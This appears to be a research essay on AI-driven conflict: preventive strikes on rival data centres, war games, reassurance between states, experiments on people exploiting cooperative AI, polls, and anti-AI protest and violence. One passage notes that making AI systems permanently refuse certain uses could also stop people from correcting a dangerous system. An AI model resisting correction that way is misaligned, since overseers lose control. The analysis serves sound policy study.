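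Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the study's finding that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. This is especially so if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first state to develop AGI. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, states that are behind have time to catch up and less reason to attack.

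A simple threshold shows how much these beliefs can matter. Suppose a state attacks if

(chance the rival gains dominance) × (chance the strike works) × (loss averted) > cost of war.

The numbers below are invented, with a loss of 100 in every row.

| What leaders believe | Chance of dominance | Chance the strike works | Expected loss averted | Cost of war | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spreads slowly and is hard to stop | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 20 | No |
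| AGI brings dominance and is easy to stop | 0.6 | 0.6 | 36 | 20 | Yes |
| AGI brings dominance but is hard to stop | 0.6 | 0.3 | 18 | 20 | No |
| AGI brings dominance, is easy to stop, and war would be terrible | 0.6 | 0.6 | 36 | 50 | No |

The expected benefit of attacking is 24 times larger in the second row than in the first. Two governments looking at the same data centres could reach estimates this far apart, because nobody knows whether AGI would bring dominance. Perry World House's contributors, for instance, debate whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance at all.

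Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma in whether to tell leaders how powerful AI may become. Telling them could make them more willing to attack, but withholding this looks irresponsible. The dilemma is real, but leaders who know more may also learn that AGI is dangerous to whoever builds it. That could lead them to slow down their own programme, giving their rivals less to fear.

In the RAND study, a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one, whereas MAIM is mainly about states that attack because they are behind. A plausible explanation for the RAND result is that a state with AGI knows what the technology can do and may have better weapons. Suppose a laggard would lose 100 if the leader gained dominance, and it sees a 30 percent chance of that and a 50 percent chance of stopping it by attacking. Attacking would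 avert an expected loss of 15 but cause a loss of 20, so the laggard would not attack. A state that already has AGI might lose only 40 if a rival caught up, but see a 50 percent chance of that and an 80 percent chance of preventing it. Attacking would avert an expected loss of 16 and cause a loss of only 5, so it would attack.

### Does it help to harden data centres?

Clark reports that the RAND study recommends making AI infrastructure harder to destroy, for example by dispersing and fortifying data centres and building spare ones. Doing so would move a state from the second row of the table to the third. However, *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects were highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

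Both could be right, depending on which attacks the defences can stop. Suppose leaders see a 60 percent chance that a rival will gain dominance, which would mean a loss of 100 for them. A cyberattack would mean a loss of 5 and work 40 percent of the time, for an expected net gain of 19. A missile strike would mean a loss of 20 and work 60 percent of the time, for an expected net gain of 16, so they choose the cyberattack. If better computer security cuts the cyberattack's chance of success to 5 percent, it is no longer worthwhile, and they choose missiles. If fortified buildings also cut the missiles' chance of success to 30 percent, neither attack is worthwhile.

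Delaney accordingly gives opposite advice to people with different aims. Those who favour MAIM might avoid the highest level of computer security, so that rivals could observe AI projects and sabotage them without missiles. They might also put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Those who want the United States to race might harden its data centres early. Limiting security seems to be one of the less practical parts of MAIM, because few companies would choose to leave their models easy to steal, and criminals may also be able to steal a model that a foreign government can steal.

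The threshold also leaves out the option of waiting. A state that waits may learn that its rival's project has stalled, or may find another way to keep up. An attack may also only delay the project. Six extra months help the attacker a great deal if it can use them to catch up or make a deal, but very little if it will be in the same position afterwards.

### Osirak, Lop Nur and the Gulf

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 met most of the conditions for a preventive attack. The reactor was a single building near Baghdad. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already at war with Iran, so it could do little to retaliate. Israeli leaders thought an Iraqi bomb would threaten their country's existence.

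The strike destroyed the reactor but may not have made Israel safer. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, though one that took a slower and more difficult technical route. A state that lost its data centres might likewise move its AI work to secret sites, where inspectors would find it much harder to monitor.

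The United States faced a similar choice in the 1960s, as China prepared to test its first nuclear bomb at Lop Nur. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe the debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), using declassified records. President Kennedy took the threat very seriously, and in 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against China. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study then concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify great political damage or high military risks. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack. China tested its bomb a month later.

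American officials were probably right that a small Chinese nuclear arsenal would not let China dominate the United States. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would bring dominance would think they had far more to lose. But attacking would also be more dangerous. In 1964 China could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the United States still held back. Today both countries have nuclear weapons, so either would risk nuclear retaliation by attacking the other's data centres.

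Data centres are more like Osirak in that the most important ones are large, easy to find and few in number. Delaney notes that AI computing is currently very centralised. A state can therefore probably do serious damage to a rival's programme, and the main question is whether it would accept the consequences.

States already attack data centres in wartime. In March 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Iran was then at war with the United States and Israel, and Amazon is a prominent American company with buildings within range, so AI progress was probably not the motive. Damaging cloud services in the Gulf would also have done little to slow the leading AI developers, whose largest data centres are in the United States. The strikes are therefore poor evidence for MAIM, and fit better with Delaney's remark that attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if China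 and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

### What war games add

No state is known to have attacked another to stop it from building AGI, so researchers have used games to simulate the situation. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games over four years. Governments that fell behind sometimes used force. Players also made international agreements, though these did not always hold.

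TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China to slow Chinese AI development. The moderator then announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the world's most advanced chip factories are. Both teams believed reaching AGI first would bring unimaginable power and riches.

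In "Two Moonshots", an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants discussed how American security could be at risk if a Chinese company reached AGI first. Their views about the advantage of being first also influenced how seriously they considered responses that might help American AI development but make a crisis or war more likely. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage would last. The exercise supports the RAND study on preventive attack, though RAND produced both.

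Games of this kind can reveal options that planners have missed and arguments that people find persuasive under pressure, but they are a poor way to estimate how often governments would use force. Players don't face the real consequences of an attack, and they have hours to make decisions that governments might debate for months. The designers also decide how powerful AGI is and what each move does. When the moderator in TIME's exercise announced a greater risk of invasion, the players were learning what the moderator or the designers expected. Although 43 games are a fair number, the main findings come from the facilitators' impressions.

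A more useful test would vary what the players believe. Some groups could be told that AGI brings lasting dominance, and others that rivals would catch up within a year. Any difference in their use of force would show how much that belief mattered, at least to people playing a game.

*Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States hold a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to keep China from getting AGI. The exercise would not commit anyone to an attack, and it could just as well convince officials that an attack would be a mistake.

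The CNAS report is fairly sceptical that building AGI would automatically bring either country geopolitical dominance, which is the belief that would make an attack most tempting. The country would still have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence, and this might sometimes prove unworkable. The report also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in China but does not guide the AI community there as it does in Silicon Valley, and might never do so.

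CNAS divides the coming competition between two countries into four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. A state afraid of a rival's monopoly would have most reason to attack in the cusp phase, and a state protecting its own monopoly would attack while only it had AGI. But CNAS warns that the phases could be hard to tell apart if nobody can see AGI arrive. A government might then attack too late, or attack a rival that was nowhere near AGI.

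CNAS also recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI, create diplomatic channels with China, and prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. Theft is far less dangerous than bombing, and a country that expects it could copy a rival's AGI within months has much less reason to start a war to stop the rival from building it.

### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

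A state that leads in AI could also reduce the danger by convincing its rivals that it would not use AI to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. It defines "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage from AI to threaten another country's survival. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

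Patell and Guest think complete reassurance would be very hard but may not be necessary. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would use one to trample others. If the rival thinks each of these is 80 percent likely, the chance that all three hold is about 51 percent. A strike that would work 60 percent of the time and avert a loss of 100 then has an expected benefit of about 31, which is more than a loss of 20 from war. If the United States can persuade the rival that trampling is only half as likely, the expected benefit falls to about 15 and the rival does better to wait, even though it still sees about a one in four chance that the United States would trample it.

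The obvious step is to make a public promise, since a government that breaks one may lose the trust of other countries and its own voters. But voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary if their country gained from it, and a state that dominated the world would need other countries' trust less. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, because a penalty that seems large today may seem trivial to a state with overwhelming power. This is a version of the commitment problem that Goldstein sees between humans and AI systems.

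Spending money to prove good intentions would not help much either. An aggressive state that expected to gain 100 from overpowering its rivals would be willing to spend 30 to keep them from attacking first. It has more reason to pay than a peaceful state does, because it has more to gain by avoiding an early war.

Escrow might work better. The United States would hand over assets that it would get back if it kept its commitment and forfeit if it broke it. A government that valued breaking the commitment at 100 would still keep it if it stood to lose assets worth 120. But if AI made the country so rich that those assets mattered only a tenth as much, the loss would shrink to 12 and the government would break the commitment. It also isn't clear who could keep the assets out of reach of a state that could dominate everyone.

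Intentions can also change. An American president who wants to leave China alone will eventually be replaced, and overwhelming power might change that president's mind before then. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Regular diplomacy helps a little, because each meeting gives rivals fresh evidence of what American leaders want, though leaders can lie.

The United States could instead try to ensure that its AI systems can't be used to trample its rivals, either because they lack the necessary abilities or because they would refuse to help even if their operators ordered them to. As a first step, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. But nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would also need to check that the systems they knew about were safe and that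 no secret ones existed. Even an AI system that did only harmless-looking research could invent something the armed forces could use.

AI systems that help to build their successors create another problem, because each one would have to refuse to build a successor without the same safeguard. Patell and Guest warn that a technique that can lock in a system's behaviour over many generations could also lock in the wrong behaviour, or stop people from correcting a dangerous system. A measure meant to prevent war between states could therefore increase the risk of losing control of AI.

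Many of these measures are aimed at the American government, although private companies are building the systems. Rivals may not distinguish between the two. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that played Go better than any human, as a sign of American state power. A company that boasts about approaching superintelligence might therefore alarm a foreign government even if the company's own government has no plans to use the technology.

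Patell and Guest claim only that restraint deserves to be weighed against the other options, not that it is the best one. Its clear advantage over MAIM is that a failed reassurance need not involve attacking anybody. Restraint also may not have to last forever, since rivals could catch up or gain other advantages. But the United States might discover that its assurances had failed only when a rival attacked, so it would need to keep talking to its rivals to learn whether they believed it.

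## Do people treat AI as a rival when they feel threatened by it?

Governments that fear a rival's AI can consider sabotage or missiles, a choice most people will never face. Psychologists have instead put thousands of people in much smaller conflicts with machines, usually over a few dollars. Other researchers have measured how much people feel threatened by robots and AI, and what they want done about the threat.

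### Taking advantage of a friendly machine

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) describes nine experiments in which about 2,000 people played one-off games for money. Some players had a human partner, while others knew that their partner was an AI system. The AI cooperated about as often as people do, because the researchers had based its choices on those of earlier human players.

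In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then share, which gives each player 70 points, or take 100 points and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents. The table shows how often people cooperated in five of the experiments.

| Game | With a human partner (%) | With an AI partner (%) |
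|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74 | 78 |
| Trust, second player | 75 | 34 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49 | 36 |
| Chicken | 69 | 56 |
| Stag hunt | 86 | 80 |
| Reciprocity, last move | 43 | 22 |

The differences for the first player in the Trust game and for the stag hunt are small enough to be due to chance. In the other rows, people cooperated clearly less with the machine. The researchers designed the Reciprocity game themselves. By its last move, the partner has taken a risk that can benefit only the other player, so if that player keeps all the money, they are exploiting an act of kindness.

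Fear does not explain these results. In the Trust game, 79 percent of second players expected a human partner to cooperate, and 83 percent expected an AI partner to. Second players also knew their partner's move before they chose, so they had no reason to fear what it would do.

The stag hunt tested whether people wanted to beat the machine. A player whose partner cooperates earns 100 points by cooperating too, but only 50 by defecting. Defecting leaves the partner with nothing, so it might appeal to someone who cared most about winning. Few players who expected their partner to cooperate chose to defect; 98 percent cooperated with a human and 91 percent with an AI. Karpus and colleagues attribute the difference to players being less confident about what the AI would do. That is plausible, but the difference could also come from a few people who enjoyed beating a machine.

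Weaker guilt fits the results better. In the Reciprocity game, people who exploited a kind AI felt much less guilty than people who exploited a kind human. They reported their feelings after the game, so weaker guilt may not have led them to defect. But it would explain why people treated the AI worse only when they could gain by it.

Other experiments have found similar behaviour. *The art of compensation*, a study of mixed groups of people and machines, cites a review of more than 90 experiments in which people tended to behave more selfishly towards computer players. It also describes a game in which six players had to avoid a shared disaster. When three of the six were AI agents that had been good at avoiding it, the groups did no better than all-human ones, but the people in them took home more money, apparently because they let the machines bear more of the cost.

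People may cooperate less with machines that always cooperate. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages before each of ten rounds with language-model agents they knew were machines. They cooperated with fair agents about as much as with other people, but less with agents that were selfish or always cooperated.

The gap between how people treat humans and AI also varies by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with the 604 Americans who had played the same two games, the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, for the earlier paper. Among second players in the Trust game, 66 percent of the Japanese cooperated with a human and 56 percent with an AI, a much smaller gap than among the Americans, at 75 and 34 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma,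 the Japanese rates were almost the same, at 41 and 42 percent.

Japanese players who exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6. Americans rated theirs at 0.7 after exploiting the AI and 1.5 after exploiting a human. One possible explanation is that people in Japan are more likely to believe that robots can have emotions, but the researchers call this speculative.

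The claim in the paper's abstract that the exploitation of cooperative machines is "absent in Japan" is too strong. If a gap of the observed size exists, the Japanese sample had only a 23 percent chance of detecting it. There is stronger evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, though it comes mainly from the Trust game.

None of these machines threatened anybody, so the games can't show how people would treat an AI that did. But they show that people can treat a machine badly without seeing it as an enemy. That is a problem for Salib and Goldstein's hope that trade would prevent conflict between humans and AI systems, because trade requires people to keep their side of a deal even when they could gain by cheating. Karpus and colleagues warn that AI systems that learn from how people treat them may become less cooperative.

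### What makes a machine feel threatening

Psychologists who study prejudice distinguish between two kinds of threat that people see in another group. Realistic threats are to people's jobs, resources or physical safety, while identity threats are to what makes their own group distinct. Butler complained that humans would lose first place to machines, which is an identity threat because his machines kept people comfortable. A war over resources, as in Goldstein's model, would be a realistic threat.

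Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with a robot. Some saw an android with hair, skin and clothes, built to look like its own engineer. Others saw a NAO, which has a human shape but is clearly a machine. Both robots spoke the same words in the same voice. In half the videos, the robot and the narrator claimed that the new robots could outperform people at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. In the other half, they said only that the robots could do these things.

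When viewers were told that the robots outperformed people, those who saw the android found robots in general more threatening than those who saw the NAO did, and were less willing to support robotics research. Without that claim, the two robots did not differ significantly in how threatening they seemed. So it may take both a human appearance and superior ability to alarm people. A chatbot might therefore frighten people less than a humanoid robot, even if the chatbot is far more capable.

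People also find machines more threatening when they believe the machines are autonomous. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots at work. One group learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, while the other learned that they could only follow commands. The first group saw robots as a greater threat, both realistic and to identity, and was more opposed to robotics research. Realistic threats often accounted for more of this opposition than identity threats did.

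A larger and more recent set of experiments found the same sense of threat, but no increase in opposition to AI. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) gave 2,702 people a short description of an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Autonomy made people see AI as more of a threat, but it had no effect on the policies they wanted. Sentience increased people's concern for how AI is treated more than autonomy did, but its effect on perceived threat was inconsistent.

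The two results may differ because the robots in the 2017 video could disobey. Disobedience is close to loss of control, whereas an AI can govern itself without defying anyone. People may also have made up their minds about AI policy by 2025, so that a short text could not change their views. *Robocalypse?*, a 2021 paper on attitudes to robots, suggests another reason. It proposes that autonomy makes people's views of robots both more positive and more negative, because an autonomous robot is more of a threat but also saves more work. Someone who feels both effects could well become more afraid but no more willing to ban anything. De Garis noticed the same mixed feelings in his lecture audiences.

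### Does a shared threat unite people?

If people saw AI as a common enemy, they might put aside their quarrels with one another. Jackson, Castelo and Gray tested a version of this idea in six studies of about 3,300 people, reported in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020). Participants who had been thinking about robot workers were less prejudiced against people of other races and religions, and more willing to accept them as leaders or relatives. In a simulated economy, they also set more equal wages. The researchers attribute these results to robots making the differences between humans look small.

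In the same year, Gamez-Djokic and Waytz found nearly the opposite in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*. They combined surveys from the United States and Europe with their own experiments, covering more than 31,000 people. People who worried more about automation viewed immigrants more negatively and were more likely to favour restricting immigration. One experiment also suggested that automation could lead people to discriminate against immigrants when deciding whom to lay off.

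The two papers are partly about different questions. Thinking about how strange robots are may make people feel closer to other humans, but people who expect a robot to take half of the jobs at the local warehouse have to compete with each other for the rest, and may want fewer competitors. This would explain why an identity threat might unite people while a threat to jobs divides them. The explanation is incomplete, however, because Jackson and colleagues also asked about robots as workers, and found that people who were more anxious about them tended to be less anxious about other groups of humans.

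Machines can also bring people together without frightening them. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cites work by Igwe and Durrheim in which adding artificial agents to a group made its human members favour their own side less. Those agents encouraged people to cooperate, so we can infer little from the result about how people respond to a common enemy.

Less prejudice also doesn't mean that people would resist machines together. Participants in these studies didn't have to give anything up to stop a machine, or trust strangers to do the same. An AI race makes uniting even harder, because the dangerous machine may belong to another country.

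### What people tell pollsters

Polls suggest that many people are worried about AI. In a 2023 survey that Pauketat and colleagues cite, 48 percent of American adults agreed that AI was a likely cause of human extinction. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. But the Pew question covers concerns of any kind, from poor customer service to human extinction, so we can't tell from it how many people feel that their survival is at stake.

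Survey questions about superintelligence address this more directly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 and found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would support development after enough testing, a group that might include many AI developers.

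In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Nine percent preferred to develop it as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Most respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal.

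Many Americans therefore seem to want two things that could conflict. None of these questions measures whether people would still accept a slower American programme if China kept going at full speed. Someone who answers "slow down" may be imagining that everybody slows down, which in stag hunt terms is a preference for mutual restraint.

A better poll would randomly split its sample in half, ask both halves the same question, and mention China to only one. If support for slowing down were 70 percent without the mention of China and 40 percent with it, a government could expect to overcome much of the public's resistance by talking about the race. If support were still 65 percent with the mention, talking about the race would be much less effective.

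### Fear of AI and support for military AI

A survey about military uses of AI gives some indirect evidence on how fear of AI combines with fear of other countries. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analyses answers that the polling company Ipsos collected in January 2026 from 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six uses on a scale from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

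The survey also measured how dangerous people thought AI was, with questions on whether it would cause widespread unemployment, help parties manipulate voters, take away people's control over their lives, and threaten humanity's existence if nobody checked its development. People who saw more risk were slightly more supportive of military AI, although the researchers had predicted they would be less supportive. Each extra point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support, after accounting for people's other views. Each extra point of perceived benefit was associated with 0.45 points more, and each extra point of hawkishness, meaning readiness to use military force, with 0.17.

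The effect of perceived risk is small. Someone who gave AI the highest possible risk score would on average be only 0.6 points more supportive than someone who gave it the lowest, if their other views were the same. It is still surprising that greater perceived risk goes with more support. This is true even for the system that kills without human intervention, which was the least popular use in every country.

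Jungherr and colleagues suggest that there may be a security dilemma. People who think AI is powerful and dangerous may conclude that their own army needs it because other armies will have it. If so, fear of AI would make people want more of it, at least in their own army.

Other results from the same survey fit this explanation badly. People with more confidence in international rules and cooperation were more supportive of military AI, whereas a security dilemma should make it most attractive to people who think those rules are failing. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive, as one would expect. But distrust of China made no clear difference anywhere, including in Taiwan and the United States. If fear of China's AI were driving Americans to support military AI, Americans who distrusted China should have been more supportive.

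Jungherr and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that some people may regard AI as important in every respect and so rate its risks, benefits and military value highly. Respondents took the survey only once, so it can't settle which explanation is right, but the results give reason to doubt that fear of AI will automatically turn into opposition to it.

### From worry to action

Telling a pollster that superintelligence should be illegal takes little effort, but acting on that view takes time and money and rarely changes anything. Suppose a ban would be worth $100,000 to someone, and one more person at a march raises the chance of a ban by one in ten million. Marching is then worth one cent to them, while a day off work might cost them $150. They could answer the poll sincerely and still stay at home. People who do march are usually angry, feel a duty or have friends who are going,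 and polls about AI seldom measure any of these.

Feeling threatened by AI also does not determine whom people oppose. Someone who fears for their job might want compensation, retraining or fewer immigrants, while someone who fears extinction might want a treaty, or might want their own country to win the AI race. Many people who fear AI also use it every day and would miss it.

Averages may be a poor guide to the most serious forms of resistance, such as arson, which one person can carry out without the support of millions of voters that a ban needs. If one in a million of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States were willing to use violence against AI companies, that would be 270 people, far too few to show up in a survey of 2,000.

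## Who has acted against AI so far, and what moved them?

Most people known to have acted against AI by December 2026 did so lawfully, and the best-documented cases are American. They usually opposed data centres, the buildings full of servers that train and run AI models. A smaller number campaigned against superintelligence, and a handful damaged property or attacked someone.

### Local campaigns against data centres

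Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks disputes over data centers, found 142 activist groups in 24 states in an early count, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. Over two years, local opposition had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that the number of groups had reached 396 by the end of 2025. Data Center Watch (2026) counted 833 in 49 states by March 2026. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion from January to March.

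Growth then slowed. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives the April to June figures as 45 projects, $68 billion and 843 groups. Opposition may have levelled off, but developers may also have started to avoid hostile towns, and some towns now act before anyone applies to build. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 because its water supply is limited, although it had no specific proposal to consider. It also reports that Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in a neighbouring town across the state line.

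The dollar totals probably make the opposition look more effective than it is. Delays made up nearly three-quarters of the value in the first report, and a delayed project may still go ahead. The counts are also hard for outsiders to check because Data Center Watch sells its project-level data.

State governments have acted too. Legislators filed more than 300 data-centre bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria. Maine's House voted in April to block most data centres until November 2027 (Wu, *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*), but the governor vetoed the moratorium. New York's governor later launched a one-year moratorium on very large data centres, the first to apply statewide. Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit and a pause in connections to the electricity grid.

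Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed local politicians who had approved a data centre, according to The Week's *AI*. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Capital B also cites an estimate by Data Center Resistance, an opposition group, that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

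Many of the measures in the other nine states apply only to data centers above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or for a limited period, such as 180 days. Capital B therefore overstates the results when it says that voters in those states either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports at least six outright bans. It also describes a ten-year ban in Kansas, reversible only by another public vote, on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

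It is less clear that data centres decided contests between candidates. In Texas, the Democrat who unseated Abbott had called for an immediate moratorium on data centres, but Abbott had already restricted them. In September, Data Center Watch found limited evidence that the issue consistently decides elections.

### What the local campaigns want

The first Data Center Watch report attributed the opposition largely to local concerns, such as utility bills, water, noise, property values and green space. Accounts from November are similar. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, told Capital B that voters brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he asked about their problems. In FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University says worries about electricity bills and the grid were equally common in Ohio's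 cities, suburbs and farming areas.

Some communities also have past experience with polluters. Black-led groups in Memphis challenged pollution from a data centre run by Elon Musk's xAI. In Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents had long fought pollution from warehouses and trucks, nearly 80 percent of voters chose to restrict data centres. Secrecy adds to distrust. Tom's Hardware describes a project that used 29 million gallons of water over 15 months before low water pressure alerted its neighbours.

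Only 8 percent of Americans who say they oppose data centres live near one, according to an advisory firm's report that Fortune (2026) covered on 22 June. This could mean that many opponents have wider objections to AI. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all Americans live near a data centre, and a data centre can also raise electricity bills for people in other counties.

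The demands are better evidence of what people want. A 25-megawatt cap keeps large data centres out of a town but leaves developers free to build them elsewhere. It therefore addresses worries about local water use or noise but does little to protect anyone from extinction. Some voters may have supported these measures in the hope of slowing AI, but a campaign mainly intended to do that would probably ask for national or international limits.

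Local limits on new data centres may help some companies in the AI race. The National Law Review notes that existing data centres become more valuable when new ones are harder to build, because they face less competition. A company that already has sites and power may therefore lose less than a newcomer.

### Organised protest

In July 2026, opponents of AI data centres held 142 protests across 42 states in one weekend. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* that police have arrested scores of Americans who protested at local meetings or defied the officials running them.

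PauseAI and Stop AI campaign to halt the development of more powerful AI, largely because they fear it could kill everyone. Compared with the data-centre campaigners, their supporters better fit the claim that people will act to survive superintelligence. Both groups reject violence, so counting only attacks would miss most of the people who act out of fear of extinction.

### Vandalism

In September 2026, about ten people damaged the Montreal offices of Mila, Quebec's AI research institute. A nearby building belonging to an AI company was also vandalised. Wilkins's headline refers to ransacking, but the police statement describes only smashed windows and graffiti. One slogan read "burn the data centers". Police questioned a 25-year-old woman found near the scene and released her without conditions. No one seems to have been charged by December.

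Nobody has reported what the group wanted beyond the slogans. Mila would be an odd target for people who feared extinction, since its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists to warn of it. The group may not have known this, or may have objected to all AI research.

Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026) mentions that people have also set fire to driverless Waymo cars and painted graffiti on robots. It attributes these acts to a general backlash against technology, but does not give the motives of the people involved.

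### Attacks on people

Early on 6 April 2026, somebody fired into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son were inside. Neither was hurt. The attacker left a note that read "No data centers". Most reports give 13 shots, though Gibson puts the number at 15 or more in WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*.

Days earlier, a city commission had approved a $500 million data centre that Gibson supported. The site is in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighbourhood that a lead facility and other industry had already polluted. Residents had protested for months. Police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident", but they had not publicly identified a suspect or shared details about a motive when IBTimes UK's *Home of US Politician Supporting Data Centres Shot* appeared in April. No arrest seems to have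 been reported since.

Prosecutors say that on 10 April Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set a gate alight but injured nobody. Prosecutors say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill the people inside. They also say he carried a document that listed AI executives and warned of humanity's "impending extinction". In it he allegedly wrote that he "must lead by example" since he was going to urge others to kill, according to *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Newsmax.

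Moreno-Gama faces state charges that include attempted murder and attempted arson, and federal charges over an unregistered firearm and the use of explosives. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson in May, as AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports. His lawyer blamed a mental health crisis for his actions and said Moreno-Gama had publicly supported peaceful measures against the dangers of AI.

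The last court hearing covered in detail was on 8 July. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the court heard Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which allows treatment in place of prosecution, though the defence was not pursuing this at the time. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, and no trial or verdict seems to have been reported by December.

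Two days after the firebombing, police arrested a man and a woman in their twenties for allegedly firing a gun outside Altman's house. The Week does not report a motive.

Another case is only loosely connected to AI. By late June, the FBI had announced that it had stopped a plot to attack a martial arts event outside the White House. According to *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026), one suspect had allegedly been in recent contact with an anti-government religious group, whose many complaints included data centres using up communities' water.

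### How many acted to survive superintelligence?

The table codes each case by the motives reported for it. "Unknown" means that nobody has reported enough to tell.

| Case | Extinction | Jobs | Water, bills or pollution | Distrust of elites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local campaigns and votes | Seldom reported | Seldom reported | Main motive | Some |
| PauseAI and Stop AI | Main motive | Secondary | Secondary | Some |
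| Shooting at Gibson's home | No sign | No sign | Likely, from the note | Unknown |
| Firebomb at Altman's home | Main motive alleged | No sign | No sign | Some |
| Gunfire outside Altman's home | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Plot against the White House event | No sign | No sign | Weak sign | Likely |
| Vandalism in Montreal | Unknown | Unknown | Possible | Unknown |

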